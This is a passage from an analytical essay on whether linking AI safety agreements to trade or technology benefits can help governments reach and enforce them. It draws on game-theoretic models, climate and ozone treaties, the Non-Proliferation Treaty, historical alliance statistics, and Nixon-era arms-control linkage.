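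A noisy issue can therefore harm a clear one so much that linking them isn't worthwhile. Thomas found that when bad months hit the noisy market more than half the time, companies could sometimes still deter cheating there by threatening to end cooperation in the clear market, but they would earn less than by keeping the two apart. With less noise, linking could raise profits if companies could not sustain cooperation in the noisy market alone. The AI agreement in the example also cannot be sustained alone.

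Thomas also observed that companies should punish a bad result no more than they must to deter cheating, because they will sometimes punish the innocent. Limiting the punishment in this way can save the linked deal. Suppose false alarms concern only AI, since everyone can see a tariff. An accusation about AI suspends both agreements for six periods, while a broken tariff promise ends both permanently. A government that cheated on AI alone would then gain 10 and lose about 10.3, and one that cheated on both would gain 14 and lose about 14.3. The linked deal barely holds, but it is worth more to each side than a trade agreement alone.

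Suspending the whole deal for six periods would be dangerous if it cut off the hotline governments use to warn each other of AI accidents. They could exempt the hotline, but then they could not use its suspension as a punishment. Because the full punishment is barely enough to deter violations, another part of the deal would have to make up for the lost deterrence.

### Lasting agreements and hard bargaining

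An agreement that would be easy to enforce can still be hard to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two governments that must choose between two deals before they can start cooperating. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Holding out is more attractive if they expect the deal to last, because the winner will enjoy better terms for longer. Giving more weight to future benefits therefore discourages governments from breaking a deal, but it also encourages them to delay agreeing to one.

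Fearon calculates how long the standoff lasts on average, unless one side gives in at once:

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, the two governments divide a benefit of 1 per year. The first gets all of it under the deal it prefers (x = 1) and none under the other (y = 0). Each government loses 5 per year without cooperation (c₁ = c₂ = 5) and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year (r). The average delay before they agree is one year, and they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If r falls to 5 per cent, the average delay doubles to two years. If r stays at 10 per cent but each government loses only 1 per year without a deal, the average delay rises to five years.

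According to the formula, delay grows when governments care more about the future or when the rival deals differ more, and it shrinks when going without a deal costs more. Doubling every payoff leaves the delay unchanged, so a more valuable agreement does not necessarily take longer to reach. Adding trade to AI talks would therefore prolong them only if it increased the difference between the rival deals by a larger proportion than it increased the cost of going without a deal.

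Fearon concedes that the theory gives no clear answer when governments can offer many compromises instead of choosing between two deals. But trade history fits his account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired.

His model also implies that governments have no reason to haggle if they expect every possible deal to be unenforceable. They may instead sign something vague for political reasons, or discuss how to make monitoring possible. A quick agreement on AI may therefore be a sign that it requires little of anyone. The United States and China agreed quickly on their incident channel, which is consistent with this reading, although such a channel is also cheap and useful to both.

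### How well AI fits these assumptions

The basic model assumes that the other side always discovers cheating within one period. That is realistic for tariffs, which governments publish and importers pay, but much less so for AI, because a laboratory can skip a test or train a forbidden model without any outward sign. Suppose cheating on AI gains 10 in every period until inspectors catch it, and there are no false alarms. The linked deal then holds only if inspectors have at least an even chance of catching it in each period. Linkage still helps, because the AI agreement alone would fail even with perfect inspection, but inspectors may not have an even chance of catching secret training.

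Slow detection similarly weakens enforcement. If inspectors always catch cheating on AI but take two periods to do so, a cheater gains 10 twice, which is worth 18 today. The loss of both agreements starts a period later, so it is worth only 16 today, less than the gain from cheating. Fearon's enforcement condition also becomes harder to meet the longer detection takes.

The gains from cheating on AI may also be permanent. A government can undo much of the harm from cheating on trade by restoring a tariff, but a rival that has learned to build a more capable model keeps that knowledge. Suppose the cheater gains 10 at once and then an advantage worth 2 in every later period, which adds 8 in today's value. Cheating on both agreements then gains 22 and loses 20. If the new model also made the cheater's economy less dependent on trade, the threatened tariffs would do less harm too.

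Musgrave objects that McGinnis and Lohmann assume both sides are worse off without cooperation. A government that believes it is winning an AI race may disagree. In the example, a government would gain 10 by cheating on the AI agreement, and the trade agreement can offset only 8 of that. The AI agreement must therefore be worth at least 0.5 per period to each government, and the deal fails if either one is confident enough of winning to value it at less.

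Threats to punish a breach in one area by retaliating in another may also be weaker in practice than in theory. Musgrave cites work by the political scientist Michael Tomz, who found little support for the idea that creditors make governments repay their debts by threatening their trade. Unlike a missed debt payment, a skipped AI safety test is not public or easy to prove, so a government that cancelled a trade deal over one would have to persuade its own exporters, as well as its rival, that the breach was real.

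Enforcement linkage therefore suits some AI commitments much better than others. A trade penalty could plausibly back a promise to declare large data centres or to let inspectors in to count chips, since they could check compliance fairly quickly and with few mistakes. A promise not to train a certain kind of model in secret needs stronger enforcement because the temptation to break it is greater, but a trade penalty is also most likely in this case to come too late or to fall on a government that kept its word.

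## Using trade and technology benefits to bring countries into a treaty

Retaliation in kind works even worse in a treaty with many members than between two governments. If one country in twenty refuses to test its AI models and the other nineteen stop testing in response, they punish each other as well as the country that refused. A country can therefore stay out of the treaty and still get most of its benefits, which economists call free-riding.

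Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated how much free-riding weakens climate policy. In his basic model, a country acting only in its own interest sets a carbon price in proportion to its share of world output, because it ignores the harm its emissions do elsewhere. The average price is a tenth of the efficient price if there are ten equal countries, and about 12 per cent of it given the actual sizes of the world's economies. Agreements without penalties on non-members help only a little. When countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable, because each new member obliges the others to do more, which makes leaving more attractive.

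### Critical mass

Suppose twenty countries are considering a treaty. A country that joins gives up 4 units of welfare, and its efforts provide 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all twenty joined, each would be 16 units better off. But whatever the others do, a country that stays out keeps 4 units and loses only 1, so no country joins.

Suppose that members also give each other access to trade or technology, and that each member gains 0.5 from every other member. This is a club good, a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. A country that joins k others gives up 4 and receives 1 + 0.5k, so it breaks even if there are six others and comes out ahead if there are seven or more. The treaty therefore has two stable outcomes, no members or all twenty, and needs a critical mass to get from the first to the second.

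Trade sanctions on outsiders work in the same way. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that sanctions make every country want to join if enough others do, although each would still prefer to have the others do the actual work. A minimum participation clause can solve the problem of who goes first. If the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it, no early member risks giving up 4 for very little. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that when a treaty has such a clause, a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation without any country having to restrict trade.

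Taking away an existing benefit can require a larger group of members than offering a new one. Suppose all twenty countries already trade with each other, each gains 0.5 from every partner, and members must stop trading with outsiders. A country that joins then loses its trade with everyone still outside. Joining is worthwhile only if at least 13 others have joined, compared with seven when members offer a new benefit. This is one reason trade threats are more believable from a large group than from a small one.

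### Whether countries would choose the link

Before a treaty can be tied to trade or technology benefits, countries have to agree to link them. In *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori model identical countries that vote on linking two agreements before they negotiate. One agreement covers a problem such as emissions, where countries that don't join benefit anyway. The other covers shared research, whose results members can largely keep to themselves. The vote must be unanimous, and a cautious country supports the link only if the worst outcome it could get with the link is better than the best it could get without it.

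In a model where linking an emissions agreement to a research agreement draws more countries into the emissions agreement, the linked treaty provably never has more members than the research agreement would have had alone. For example, three countries might sign a separate emissions agreement and all twenty a separate research agreement, while twelve sign the linked one. The link then adds nine members to the emissions agreement and removes eight from the research agreement, and countries vote for it only if the gain is worth more to them than the loss.

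In one account of research cooperation, members gain both from better technology and from an advantage over competitors outside the group. That advantage disappears once everyone joins, so past a certain size, each new member makes membership less valuable to the others. Countries with advanced AI might be reluctant to share it widely for the same reason.

A compulsory link can also break up an agreement that would have held without it. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* shows this for some cases, in a model where countries could otherwise choose different partners for each issue. In the example above, if joining cost one country 12 instead of 4, it would stay out even if nineteen others joined, because it would gain only 10.5. The members would then lose trade with it without gaining its cooperation on safety.

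### Tariffs on outsiders

Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would maintain a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 versions in a model of 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined. The table shows how the results changed with the carbon price.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Effect of the tariff |
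|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All regions join at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | 5% secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Full participation at no tariff tested |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of facing the tariff does not, so most countries would rather pay the tariff. With so few members left to impose it, the penalty for staying out shrinks further. At medium tariffs, the $100 club achieved a lower average carbon price than the $50 club.

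Nordhaus gives an example in which all other rich countries have joined a climate club with a carbon price of $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff on outsiders, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off, but $36.7 billion of this comes from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders, which do not retaliate in the model. Again assuming no retaliation, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2 per cent tariff even as the club's only member. A club in the model needs no critical mass because its members gain from taxing imports from outsiders.

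*Boon or Bane* finds that when countries outside a climate coalition can retaliate, the threat of tariffs may bring all of them in only if the coalition is already large enough. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differ.

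More recent work still supports the basic idea. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that a club using tariffs as a penalty could achieve between 33 and 68 per cent of the best possible cut in emissions. The lower figure is for a club started by the European Union (EU) alone, and the higher one is for a club started by the EU, the United States and China together. They also estimate that border taxes based on the carbon in each product would achieve only 3.4 per cent of that cut. Such taxes make particular goods more expensive but give governments little reason to join a club.

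No government has yet tried this kind of penalty on climate. Nordhaus thought countries would first have to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he warned of the danger to open trade. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club designed to fit existing WTO rules.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best evidence that a trade threat can bring countries into a treaty. Its members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They later extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, including many electronics. They dropped this idea in 1993 because detecting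 any traces the chemicals left would have cost far more than it was worth, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

The threat of trade restrictions mattered to South Korea because it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty put its American and European markets at risk. The country was making a growing share of its own ozone-depleting chemicals and could probably have become self-sufficient, but it joined in 1992. The members never adopted the ban that most endangered its exports, which would have covered goods made with the chemicals.

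India and China, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, refused to join the Montreal Protocol without money. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for the accession of India and China. The OECD concluded that by bringing in these two countries, the fund gave the treaty enough members for its trade restrictions to make joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. Every country had ratified the treaty by 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*.

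The threat to restrict trade was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without a ban, factories could have moved to non-members and supplied the world from there. Barrett considers this the main source of the threat's credibility. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he also writes that members never had to impose the restrictions. The OECD's chronology supports a slightly weaker conclusion, since the first import ban took effect when few developing countries had joined.

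The treaty was fairly cheap for what it achieved. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and China's consumption of the main chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994. But Barrett acknowledges that conditions were unusually favourable, because substitutes were affordable and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones.

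### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. It did not penalise countries that stayed out, but its minimum participation clause prevented it from taking effect until 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent, rejected the treaty in 2001. The treaty then could not take effect without Russia, which accounted for about 17 per cent.

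The EU wanted to save the Kyoto Protocol, and Russia wanted to join the WTO, which required the EU's agreement. In May 2004 the two settled the terms on which the EU would support Russian entry. President Vladimir Putin said the EU's flexibility in the talks would help speed up Russia's ratification of Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn, and it took effect in February 2005.

This was tactical linkage, and it worked in the narrow sense that Russia joined. The EU made concessions, including accepting a gradual rise in Russia's low domestic gas prices when it had wanted much more. But Russia's own target did almost nothing for the climate. Kyoto allowed Russia to emit as much as in 1990, and its emissions in 2005 were about 29 per cent below that level because its economy had shrunk after the Soviet collapse. This gave Russia surplus permits it could sell, and Barrett attributes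 its participation to them. The WTO deal may therefore have affected when Russia joined more than whether it did.

The Kyoto Protocol clause that protected early members also gave great bargaining power to the last country needed for the treaty to take effect. Russia benefited from this, as did Canada and Japan, which made their ratification depend on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. An AI treaty that could not take effect without one particular country would give that country a similar opportunity. The EU had little left to offer Russia once it had approved Russia's terms for joining the World Trade Organization, and Russia refused a new emissions target when the protocol's first period ended in 2012.

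### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a closer parallel to AI because it offers benefits from the same technology that creates the danger. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, other members recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised to help them obtain it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

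Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and very few have built nuclear weapons. The treaty's offer of access to civilian nuclear technology is probably only part of the reason. Many members never wanted nuclear weapons, some relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and most have never operated a nuclear power station.

The exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons failed badly in some countries. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors, which it never received. It delayed inspections until 1992, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. India never joined, but it made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

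After the Indian test, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control what they sold. They became especially cautious about selling equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, which can produce material for a bomb. In 1992 they agreed to supply countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those countries opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. This made access to nuclear technology more of a benefit for treaty members. But in 2008 the exporters exempted India from the rule at the United States' request. India had stayed out of the treaty and built weapons, yet it gained much of the access that other countries had given up weapons to get.

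### Chips, computing and models as membership benefits

Suppliers can deny advanced chips, rented computing power and access to the best models to countries outside an AI treaty, so all three could in principle attract members. The number of members would matter less than in the twenty-country example, however, because a few governments control the supply of the most advanced chips. A country's decision would depend more on whether the United States and its chipmaking allies had joined. If their chips alone were worth more than 3 to it, it would be better off joining at once, however few other countries had joined. But the incentive would disappear if those governments also sold chips to outsiders, which they might do for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

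Members also have to weigh the danger of sharing the technology. In the example, when another country joins, each existing member gains 1 from the newcomer's safety efforts and 0.5 from access to what it offers, for a total of 1.5. If the technology the newcomer receives in return makes its AI more dangerous, and this harms each existing member by more than 1.5, they would do better to leave it out. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because its members helped new ones replace the dangerous chemicals.

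Nuclear exporters reduced the risk that their technology would be used for weapons by treating power reactors differently from enrichment plants. AI suppliers could make a similar distinction between selling chips and renting out computing power. A country that buys chips keeps them if it later leaves the treaty, although it will eventually want newer ones. A supplier that rents out computing power can cut it off the same day and can refuse customers who want to train very large models. Selling access to a finished model gives the supplier still more control, because it can block dangerous requests and keeps the model itself.

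Rented computing and model access are safer benefits, but they are also less attractive. A government that relies on foreign data centres or models may fear that the supplier will cut it off in an unrelated dispute. Model access is worth little to a country that can download a free model that is nearly as good. These benefits might still persuade small and middle-sized countries without a large AI industry to accept modest commitments, such as reporting incidents or testing systems before public release.

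The approach looks much weaker for China. It can build advanced models itself, and the United States cannot easily promise to supply the best chips when it regards Chinese access to them as a danger. Nordhaus's results also suggest that membership benefits become less effective at persuading countries to join as a treaty demands more. A leading country could lose far more by agreeing to restrict AI development than by agreeing to report incidents, while the chips on offer would be worth no more. They might be worth less, because a country that had agreed to train fewer large models would need fewer chips.

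## What statistical studies of linked agreements find

The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are famous partly because nearly every country joined them. Famous treaties like these are a poor guide to how often linkage works, because most failed offers are forgotten. A fairer test compares many negotiations, with and without linkage, including those that failed. The fullest such comparison covers European military alliances before 1945.

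### Trade offers in alliance talks

*Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) describes 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in an alliance. Poast looked for offers of trade concessions or foreign aid because governments usually negotiate these separately from alliances, so any that combined them must have done so by choice.

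Failed talks produce no treaty, so Poast searched for them in published diplomatic histories. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain asked Spain to open the colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused. In 1877 Britain offered Austria-Hungary money for an alliance against Russia, but no alliance followed.

Researchers who look only at signed treaties cannot tell whether linked negotiations succeed more often than others. Suppose governments signed 100 alliances, ten of them with a trade clause, and another 60 negotiations failed. If none of the failed talks included a trade offer, every linked negotiation succeeded, compared with 60 per cent of the others. If ten of them did, only half of the linked negotiations succeeded, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

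Comparing raw success rates would still be misleading, because talks with a trade offer may differ from other talks in many ways. Poast therefore used a method called matching. He paired each negotiation that had a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and compared how often the two groups reached agreement. In the 2013 article he matched talks on characteristics such as the size of the smallest army involved, whether the countries shared a border, whether a major crisis was under way and whether the same group had negotiated before.

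The dissertation *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* estimates that linking issues raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. That would turn an even chance into an 86 per cent chance.

That figure depends on historians having recorded the trade offers in failed talks as reliably as those in successful ones. They probably did not, since a successful offer appears in the treaty, while a rejected one may appear only in a diplomat's letter. When Poast allowed for missing offers, with some assumptions about how many there could be, the largest effect consistent with his data was 23 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

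The estimate also depends on very few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer. Twelve of those 20 involved trade, and some of the 12 came before 1860. If the 36-point figure is based on ten trade offers, a different outcome in one of those negotiations would change it by about ten points.

For the years from 1815 to 1859, Poast found that trade offers reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. He urges great caution about this result because the sample is small. He attributes it to European governments not much valuing trade concessions until Britain and France signed a free-trade treaty in 1860. That could explain why the offers did not help, but it is less clear why they would do so much harm. The small number of cases may be the reason the two periods show large effects with opposite signs.

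### Whether linked alliances held

Poast also tested whether allies were more likely to keep linked promises. His 2013 paper, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examined buffer states such as interwar Poland, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Promising to defend such a state is risky because its neighbours are likely to invade it, so its allies have strong reasons to abandon it. Poast argued that if a trade clause helps even there, it should help almost anywhere.

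Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than buffer states in other alliances. Third parties attacked them less often, and they avoided invasion and occupation more often.

One weakness is that an ally willing to sign a trade agreement with a vulnerable neighbouring buffer state may already have cared about that state's survival, in which case the trade clause would reflect the ally's commitment rather than cause it. Trade may also have given the ally a stake in keeping the buffer state independent. That would be a benefit of linkage, but a different one from the fear of losing a trade deal.

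This is also a hard case only because the temptation to break the promise was strong. Everyone could see whether an ally had sent troops, so Poast's test doesn't show whether linkage works when cheating is hard to see, as with secret AI training.

### Farm trade and the role of institutions

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed United States negotiations over agriculture with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. She found that Japan and the European Union, which both protected their farmers heavily, opened their farm markets more when an institution tied agricultural issues to industrial ones, as in the Uruguay Round and other world trade rounds.

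Her case studies suggest how this happened. When farm trade is negotiated alone, farmers have much to lose and few other groups pay attention. Once industrial exports depend on the same deal, manufacturers have a reason to press their government for concessions on farming. An institution makes the link more believable because a government can't easily drop the difficult issue and keep the rest.

Poast points out that Davis measured the setting of the talks, not whether anyone offered a link. Governments might also send an issue to a linked forum when they already expect to compromise on it. Still, her result concerns domestic reforms, which are closer to AI regulation than a military alliance is.

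Her mechanism needs an organised group that wants the package and an institution that keeps the issues linked. In the United States, soybean growers or aircraft makers could fill the manufacturers' role if their sales to China depended on an AI agreement. The institution is harder to find, since either government can still withdraw an issue from the negotiations.

### Debt and the threat of trade retaliation

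The theory of enforcement assumes that a government will cancel one agreement because its partner broke another. Government debt is a good place to check this because defaults are common and public. Tomz (2007), in *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt*, drew on three centuries of lending and concluded that governments repaid mainly to protect their reputation with future lenders, rather than from fear of trade sanctions. Musgrave cites this finding against threats to cancel one agreement over a breach of another.

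Rose's *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. He used fifty years of data on over 200 trading partners and a model that predicts trade between two countries from characteristics such as their size and the distance between them. After a government renegotiated its debts, its trade with its creditors was about 8 per cent a year lower for some fifteen years. But Rose acknowledged that the cause might be punishment by creditors or a shortage of the loans that finance trade.

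Recent work favours the second explanation. Essers, Marchesi and Okatan (2026), in *Sovereign Defaults and Trade*, studied 128 developing countries from 1980 to 2019. After a default on foreign creditors, imports fell sharply and stayed low, especially imports of capital goods such as machinery. Foreign lending to private companies and export credit insurance also fell. Exports, which punitive tariffs would have reduced, did not change significantly. Asonuma, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Dynamics in Sovereign Debt Crises*, similarly found that debt restructurings cut imports significantly, with a less clear effect on exports.

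Creditors sometimes use trade to put pressure on countries that default. *Sovereign defaults and international trade* (Accominotti, Albers and colleagues, 2024) describes how Germany's creditors responded to its default in the 1930s. The creditors' trade policies differed markedly, depending on how much economic leverage each had over Germany and which interest groups were influential at home.

Poast notes that Tomz tested implied linkage, in which nobody had written the threat down, so an AI agreement that named the trade penalty in advance might fare better. Without such a clause, the debt record gives little reason to expect retaliation. Banks and insurers pull back after a default because they have lost money or fear they will. A skipped AI safety test costs them nothing, so a government would have to impose the penalty deliberately.

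### Labour and environmental clauses in trade agreements

Clauses on labour rights or the environment are perhaps the closest existing parallel to an AI promise inside a trade deal. More than 60 per cent of the trade agreements signed since 2010 cover labour, according to Miravet and Martinez (2026), who describe the effectiveness of these provisions as unclear.

Francois, Hoekman and colleagues (2022), in *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives Through Trade Agreements*, tested whether environmental and social clauses change what countries do. They compared countries that had signed an agreement containing a given type of clause with countries that had not, in a sample of more than 120. They weighted the non-signatories so that their combined record moved in parallel with the signatory's before the agreement, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards. They looked at 14 environmental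 indicators, two measures of workers' rights and several measures of civil and political rights.

The studies found no evidence that labour or civil rights clauses led to improvements. Where the European Union had signed agreements with enforceable labour clauses, one measure of worker protection fell. The environmental results were mixed, and binding and non-binding clauses sometimes had opposite effects. Development aid rose for countries that accepted non-binding environmental or civil rights clauses, but not for those that accepted labour clauses.

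Some narrower studies are more encouraging. Francois and colleagues cite research that found that trade agreements tend to increase deforestation, but that binding environmental obligations can offset part of the damage. They also mention an earlier claim that binding human rights clauses improve compliance. Later researchers attributed this result partly to selection bias, because the countries that accepted such clauses were already different from those that didn't.

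These findings do not contradict Poast's, because he measured whether governments signed and, for buffer states, whether allies kept a military promise. A labour clause can serve its political purpose by winning over legislators who would otherwise reject the trade deal, even if it never changes conditions in factories. An AI testing clause added to a tariff agreement could similarly help the agreement pass without changing how AI is tested, particularly if its main purpose were to make the tariff cuts easier to defend at home.

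Governments can measure tree cover and, less well, workers' rights. They do not yet have a comparable indicator for the safety of another country's AI models, so they might not discover that a clause on AI safety had failed.

### Negotiators choose when to link

All of these studies face the problem that governments do not link issues at random. Suppose 60 of 100 negotiations are going well and each have a 90 per cent chance of success, while the other 40 are going badly and each have a 30 per cent chance. If governments make trade offers in 20 of the talks that are going well, and the offers have no effect, 90 per cent of the linked talks will succeed, compared with 60 per cent of the others, so linkage will appear to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points.

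The bias can also make effective linkage look harmful. Suppose governments make the offers in 20 of the talks that are going badly, and the offers double the chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent. The remaining talks will succeed 75 per cent of the time, so linkage will appear to reduce the chance of success.

Poast cites the political scientist George Downs and colleagues for the view that governments add issues only when they are already likely to agree on the main one. Matching removes this kind of bias only if the researcher has recorded whatever made the talks go well or badly, and Poast may have missed one such factor. In his 2019 book *Arguing About Alliances*, he argues that talks usually succeed when the parties have compatible war plans, meaning that they agree on whom they might fight and how. War plans were not among the characteristics he listed for matching in 2013. If governments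 with compatible plans were also readier to discuss trade, the 36-point figure overstates the effect of linkage because it includes some of the effect of the plans.

In *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Scott Wolford, one of the book's reviewers, notes that governments use what they already know about each other to choose whom to negotiate with. The data therefore exclude pairs of countries that considered an alliance hopeless and never began talks. A trade offer might or might not have changed their minds, and no one can tell which from records of negotiations.

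### What the 36-point figure means for AI talks

There are good reasons to doubt that the figure applies to the United States and China, because it reflects how trade offers affected European governments discussing a common enemy, not two rivals discussing AI. Trade makes both partners richer, which is welcome between allies because an ally's wealth can pay for soldiers on one's own side, but a rival's wealth can pay for the opposing side. This difference is greatest for chips and smallest for goods such as soybeans.

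The period studied is also a problem. Poast has argued that the years before 1945, when several powers competed, may be a better guide to the rest of this century than the Cold War. Tongfi Kim, another reviewer in the roundtable, has strong reservations, pointing out that alliances since 1945 have more often joined unequal partners and that nuclear weapons have changed what alliances are for.

The other side would also have to value the offer, as Poast's explanation for the results before 1860 implies. If Beijing expects Washington to reverse a tariff cut within months, it may value the cut little more than a sceptical government valued free trade in 1840.

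Even if all this held, the 36-point increase would still be an average, and applying it requires knowing the chance of agreement without a link. If that chance were already 80 per cent, the full increase would be impossible. If it were close to zero because the two governments disagreed about whether AI was dangerous, a trade offer might add nothing. The chance also depends on what is being negotiated. An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a limit on training large models, but Poast's measure would count either one as an agreement.

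The figure is therefore not useful as a forecast. It is still some evidence against the view that adding trade to security talks always overloads them, since Poast found the opposite in negotiations where governments believed their survival was at stake. A similar study of AI diplomacy would need a record of the offers each side refused. The US and Chinese governments have little reason to publish one, and missing offers of that kind lowered Poast's estimate by at least 13 points.

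## Linkage between the United States and the Soviet Union, from SALT to the INF Treaty

Unlike AI diplomacy, much of American–Soviet arms control has a record of refused offers. Historians can now read both governments' papers from private meetings, including both sides' accounts of one conversation in June 1969. These papers and later events show that President Nixon tied arms talks to the war in Vietnam, Congress tied tariffs on Soviet goods to emigration, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tied missile cuts to limits on missile defence.

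### Arms talks and Vietnam, 1969

When Nixon took office in January 1969, Moscow was ready to start the strategic arms limitation talks (SALT), which were to cover long-range nuclear missiles and defences against them. President Johnson had agreed to such talks in 1968, but they fell through when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Nixon thought Moscow wanted the talks enough to make concessions in return. According to *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a volume of American diplomatic documents, he told his National Security Council on 25 January that arms talks were "certainly the carrot" for getting Soviet help with North Vietnam.

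He explained the policy in a letter to his secretary of state, William Rogers, on 4 February. He wrote that Soviet leaders could not expect cooperation in one area while they exploited tension in another. He worried that they would use arms talks as a safety valve, as he thought they had after invading Hungary in 1956. He therefore wanted the timing of SALT to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Vietnam peace talks in Paris, and he wanted the United States to keep open the option of holding no arms talks at all. But he rejected "artificial linkages" between specific points, and he accepted that scientific and cultural exchanges could continue regardless.

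Llewellyn Thompson, a veteran ambassador to Moscow, advised Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, against linkage because it might backfire. A Soviet diplomat in Washington had already warned that his government reacted badly to any hint of "blackmail" across subjects.

Nixon soon weakened the link himself. On 17 February he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that arms talks could begin before the two countries settled their political disputes, although progress in one area was bound to affect the others. About six weeks later Rogers told a visiting Soviet deputy foreign minister that Washington attached no conditions to any of these subjects. Moscow therefore had good reason to doubt that Nixon would hold up SALT over Vietnam.

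Kissinger tried again in April. He read Dobrynin a paper that Nixon had initialled, which called a Vietnam settlement "the key to everything" and gave a new peace effort about two months to succeed. Dobrynin asked whether the Americans would refuse to discuss arms or the Middle East until the war ended. Kissinger said they would keep talking, but might take measures that would complicate the situation. He also proposed sending Cyrus Vance, a former deputy secretary of defence, to Moscow to open the arms talks and secretly meet a North Vietnamese negotiator, but Moscow never replied.

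Dobrynin said that his government might recommend steps to Hanoi but would never threaten to cut off supplies, because China was already accusing Moscow of betraying a fellow socialist country. In June, as Kissinger reported in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969* (1969), Dobrynin said that Hanoi believed it knew its own needs better than Moscow did. Kissinger answered that the Soviet Union supplied 85 per cent of Hanoi's military equipment. Dobrynin complained that the Americans "always seem to link things".

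In *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin* (1969), a report that went to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, Dobrynin predicted that Nixon would keep trying to enlist Moscow's help over Vietnam and that this would slow other negotiations to some extent. He did not suggest putting more pressure on Hanoi to avoid the delay.

Washington offered to start SALT that same month, although nothing had changed in Vietnam. Moscow did not accept until October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 20 October records that Dobrynin proposed 17 November as the opening date and Nixon complained that the Soviet Union "has done nothing" about the war since the Americans stopped bombing North Vietnam a year earlier. Nixon said that trade, Berlin and European security would have to wait for a breakthrough somewhere. The arms talks still opened on 17 November.

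Linkage delayed the talks by at most about five months, from January to June, and Nixon's review of nuclear policy would have taken up some of that time anyway. In return, Moscow passed American proposals on to Hanoi but did not use its arms supplies as leverage over the North Vietnamese.

The threat was weak partly because Nixon also needed the talks, and delaying them hurt the United States too. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe a Soviet Union that was rapidly adding intercontinental missiles while the number of American missiles had stopped growing, although the Americans were preparing to put several warheads on each of theirs.

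### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

Linking limits on defensive and offensive weapons within the arms talks worked much better. Moscow wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and leave offensive missiles for later. Nixon and Kissinger refused because that deal would have constrained Safeguard, the planned American ABM system, while the Soviet missile build-up continued.

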